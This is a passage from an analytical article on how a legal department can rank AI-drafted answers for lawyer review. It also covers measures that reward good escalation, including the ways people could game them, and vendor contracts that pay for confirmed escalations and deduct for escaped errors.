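| Confidentiality clause | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| Lease renewal notice | 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 10 minutes | 3,000 |
| Supplier indemnity | 5% | 40,000 | 2,000 | 60 minutes | 2,000 |

If she starts with the least certain answer, she reads the clause and the notice and has too little time left for the indemnity. That avoids an expected loss of 700, assuming she catches any errors. If she instead ranks the answers by expected loss per hour, she reads the notice and the indemnity and avoids 2,500. The department does not need exact figures to rank them this way. Swartz (2026), in *AI-Powered Case Management*, an article for the software vendor Litify, suggests grading tasks by harm to the client, whether a mistake can be undone, legal deadlines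 and exposure of privileged material. Those grades could also set the order of a queue.

The same reasoning can be used to decide when to hire. Of Product B's 300 escalations, the first 200 to arrive would contain about 35 of the 53 errors. Suppose a good ranking puts 48 of the errors in the first 200. The last 100 escalations then contain five errors worth 25,000 in total. Reading those escalations costs 10,000, so the extra hours are still worth paying for.

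Ranking answers for review becomes dangerous if the department releases those the lawyer doesn't get to, because the threshold for review then depends on how busy she is. Checkbox describes this problem in legal departments without clear rules, where the point at which requests are escalated shifts with the workload and with who is in the office. A fixed threshold should decide which answers may go out unread, and the ranking should decide only the order of review. Requests the lawyer can't get to should wait or go to another lawyer, and their rank should rise as their deadlines approach so that minor ones don't wait forever.

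### Measures that reward good escalation

A department can use four measures to judge escalation by its results, though people can game each of them. The table applies the measures to the two products, using the response times from the earlier example.

| Measure | Product A | Product B | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped errors in a random sample of 100 unescalated requests | About 6 | About 1 | Leave difficult requests out of the sample |
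| Needless escalations | 47 | 247 | Escalate less, or make trivial edits so that a good draft counts as wrong |
| Average time to resolution | 26 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | Close requests early and log the user's next message as a new request |
| Escalations the lawyer confirms | 3 of 50 | 53 of 300 | Split one problem into several escalations |

Escaped errors matter most, and someone with no stake in the result should choose the sample and check it. In this example, 100 requests are enough to tell the products apart, because a sample of that size from Product A would almost always contain at least one error.

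Product B has five times as many needless escalations as Product A, but they make up a smaller share of its total escalations (82%, compared with 94%). The department should exclude from these figures any requests that must go to a lawyer under a written rule, whatever the draft says, such as those involving unlimited liability. Swartz recommends that reviewers approve, edit or reject each output and record a reason code. These codes would let the department distinguish changes to a legal conclusion from punctuation fixes.

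Time to resolution should run from the user's first message until the problem is solved for good, with separate figures for escalated requests. The department should also track the longest waits, because an average can hide a request that has been in the queue for six weeks.

Paying vendors for confirmed escalations fixes part of the pricing problem. Suppose the vendor earns 2 for each request its product resolves, 2 for each escalation the lawyer confirms, and nothing for needless escalations. It would earn 1,906 from Product A and 1,506 from Product B, so it would still prefer Product A. The contract also needs a deduction for escaped errors. With a deduction of 20 per error, the vendor would earn 766 from Product A and 1,366 from Product B. Any deduction above 8 would make Product B more profitable.

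In practice, the deduction would have to be based on a sample. If a lawyer checks 100 of Product B's 700 unescalated requests, each error she finds counts as seven and reduces the vendor's monthly payment by 140, or about a tenth. One unlucky sample could therefore change the price noticeably, so averaging the results over several months would be fairer. The customer also saves money whenever its own lawyer calls an answer wrong, so the contract should name an outside lawyer to settle disputed errors.
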